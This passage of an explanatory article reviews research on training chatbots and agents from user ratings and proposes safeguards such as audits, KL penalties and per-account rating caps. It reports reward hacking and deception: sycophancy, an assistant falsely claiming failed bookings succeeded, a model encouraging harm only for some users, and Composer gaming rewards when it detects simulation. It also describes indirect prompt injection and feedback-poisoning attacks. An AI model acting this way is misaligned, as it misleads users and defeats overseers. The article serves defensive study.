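We can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. The failure of the A/B test is easier to explain. OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well on them.

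After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to let some users try new models early.

### Training on "love" reactions

Meta measured the effect of this kind of training more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study used the heart-shaped "love" reactions that people can give to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand receives one.

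The researchers trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of reactions. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. They tested each on at least a million live prompts and scored helpfulness offline, using a separate model trained on expert judgements.

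| Weight on hearts | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes answered unclear messages by saying goodbye repeatedly. Per million responses, that version received about 280 more hearts and said "bye" in about 21,000 more messages.

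Safety scores also fell, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one. The live test is strong evidence that the training led users to give more hearts. But Han and colleagues don't report whether more users came back, so the test is only weak evidence that users were better off.

### What happens when users can't see the result?

An agent can also earn approval by misleading people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on feedback from simulated users. In one experiment, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

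In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. It learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect this.

The researchers tried two defences. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking experiment the assistant switched from lying to steering users away from booking.

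Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their results don't show how often real users would reward it. Meta's experiment has since shown that training on real users' reactions can also produce reward hacking, though in a much milder form. More recent research has found that training can make an agent worse even when users don't approve of harmful behaviour, for example when they politely thank the agent after it fails a task.

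In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models serve 30 simulated airline and shop customers a day for 30 days. Each night, the models trained on conversations that seemed to have gone well, judging by the customers' reactions. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. Only 20% of the conversations chosen for training had really succeeded. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of test tasks before the training and 4% after.

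Training only on conversations that had truly succeeded also lowered that model's score, to 13%, so false thanks explain only part of the fall. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the model finished at 35% after training on true successes and 2% after training on thanks.

Kongsilp also tested shopping agents whose simulated users did know whether the purchase was right. In three of five runs, the model that classified users' reactions misclassified polite goodbyes as approval on the first night, and the run then collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. This cut the share of polite complaints and goodbyes misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but left only about two accepted examples a day. Four of the five agents trained with this version did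 well for two weeks and then got worse, and Kongsilp couldn't establish why. A large product would train on far more examples at once, so a few wrong ones would matter less, but a systematic error, such as counting customers' thanks for failed bookings as success, would remain.

### Honest approval can teach the wrong rule

Even when the work is good and the user has checked it, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from their approval. Suppose a user tells the agent to read a shopping list and order everything on it, and is happy with the result. The agent should learn to follow written instructions when the user asks it to, but it may instead learn to follow any instructions it reads, including an instruction on a seller's page to add a warranty.

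In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had simulated users ask OpenClaw, a personal agent, to carry out tasks described in files, emails or chat posts, and thank it when it did. They then planted similar tasks, which the user had not requested, in new material, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Reinforcement learning on the earlier conversations increased the share of planted tasks the agent completed by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Written skills learned from the same kind of feedback increased it by 14.0 to 48.8 points.

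Adding more approved conversations helped only if they showed the agent leaving a planted task alone. With one model that learned through written skills, the agent carried out 35.8% of the planted tasks. The rate was still 35.0% after Wang and colleagues added conversations in which the agent read material without instructions. It fell to 5.8% when the added material contained a task and the user approved of the agent ignoring it. The developer of a shopping assistant should therefore include approved examples in which the assistant reads an instruction and correctly ignores it. Marking outside text as untrusted, a standard defence, only halved the rate.

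### Deliberately false feedback

Some users may give false feedback on purpose. A seller could praise an assistant whenever it recommends their shop, or a prankster could reward false answers. Because the developer trains one model for everyone, this feedback can also change how the assistant behaves for other users.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one person with an ordinary account could make a model worse using only prompts and votes. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, this feedback made a model more likely to accept invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine regression test could miss the damage.

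The only defence they tested was mixing in honest feedback, and it barely helped. With 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news over the truth 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. The number of false examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a popular product isn't safe just because it has many honest users.

The effect was usually weaker when the model wrote its own answers than when it chose between two. It used the insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but in a preliminary test it gave planted false answers only 16% of the time, even when half of 10,000 examples were false. Commercial developers may have defences that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

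*BlenderBot 3* (2022), about a chatbot that kept learning after release, reports that judging users by their whole record worked better than judging each message separately, even when half the users were trolls. But *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) points out that methods that compare each user with the others can fail when most users are trolls who coordinate.

Filtering individual examples looks less promising. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), about 2% of the training data was malicious. Most of the filters tested, which included tools for spotting unusual text and an AI judge, found none of it. The attackers in that study contributed whole training examples. A false vote may be even harder to spot, because it can be attached to an ordinary conversation.

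### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. Cursor can then treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report and use it to fix its training.

Cassano told Sequoia Capital that when Composer detects a simulated environment, it tries tricks to earn a higher reward there.

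The argument works best when users notice the harm quickly and dislike it. If Composer keeps asking pointless questions, programmers will soon get annoyed. But the developer still needs to record their annoyance in a form that affects the reward or that somebody reads. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, while the reward was still encouraging them.

The argument fails when users like the harmful behaviour. People gave Meta's chatbot more hearts as its helpfulness score fell, and those who tried OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to approve of it. Wider use helped expose the problem within days, but only after OpenAI had released the update to everyone.

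Training on user signals also fails when users can't see what went wrong. Someone who believes that a failed flight booking succeeded won't report it until they reach the airport, and by then the developer may have trained several new versions to give the same false assurance. Jackson and colleagues say that raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want, which it doesn't in either of these situations.

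### Which safeguards help?

**Several signals.** Combining signals helps most when they fail in different ways, as users' ratings and a check of the booking database do.

How the developer combines the signals also matters. Suppose a friendly goodbye scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for predicted hearts, while a useful answer scores 0.8 and 0.2. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts 0.3, the goodbye gets the higher total, 0.65 to 0.62. If the weight on hearts is cut to 0.1 and helpfulness stays at 0.7, the useful answer comes out ahead, 0.58 to 0.45. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response is already helpful enough. With a minimum helpfulness of 0.7, the goodbye would earn nothing for its hearts. They didn't test this, and it depends on a helpfulness score that the chatbot can't also learn to exploit.

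**Delayed outcomes.** Returned parcels and cancelled bookings usually come too late for a five-hour training cycle, but a developer can still use them to decide whether to keep a version or go back to an older one. Delayed outcomes can also be misleading, since an assistant that makes returns difficult will have fewer returns, and users may keep coming back to one that flatters them.

**Expert audits.** Experts who check random samples of accepted work need to see the agent's actions and the final result as well as the conversation. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) explain in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* why more ratings can't replace such checks. If 80 users praise a booking and 20 complain, the 80 may be right or may have been misled, and the developer can't tell which by averaging the votes. In their simulations, a method that used occasional audits to learn when to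 trust each rater found the right answers even when 80% of raters were adversarial, while taking the mean or median of the ratings failed.

The audits have to reach the affected tasks. If a developer audits 1% of tasks at random and a problem affects 2%, only one task in 5,000 will be both affected and audited, which is two a day if the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day. A developer who releases a new version every five hours would usually do so before auditing an affected task, and should audit more heavily where users can't check the result or a mistake would do serious harm. The auditors also need the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's testers lacked in practice.

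**Limits on change.** A developer can penalise a new version for moving too far from a reference version:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here *R* is the reward, KL measures how much the new policy π differs from the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. Meta's chatbot, for example, still learned to say goodbye even though Meta used such a penalty.

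Small changes can also add up if the developer always uses the latest version as the reference. Suppose each release makes edits 1% less often than the one before. With a release every five hours, the agent would make about 29% fewer edits after a week, although no single release would look alarming. The developer should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older version, and track behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as how often the agent asks questions, refuses requests or reports success.

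To limit false feedback, the developer can cap how many ratings from one account enter the training data. The cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage of the dataset, because the experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggest that even a small percentage of a large dataset can do damage. If the developer keeps old data, the cap should also include ratings from all earlier training cycles. With a lifetime cap of ten ratings, planting 300 false ones would require 30 accounts, which would take more effort and give the developer a better chance of noticing.
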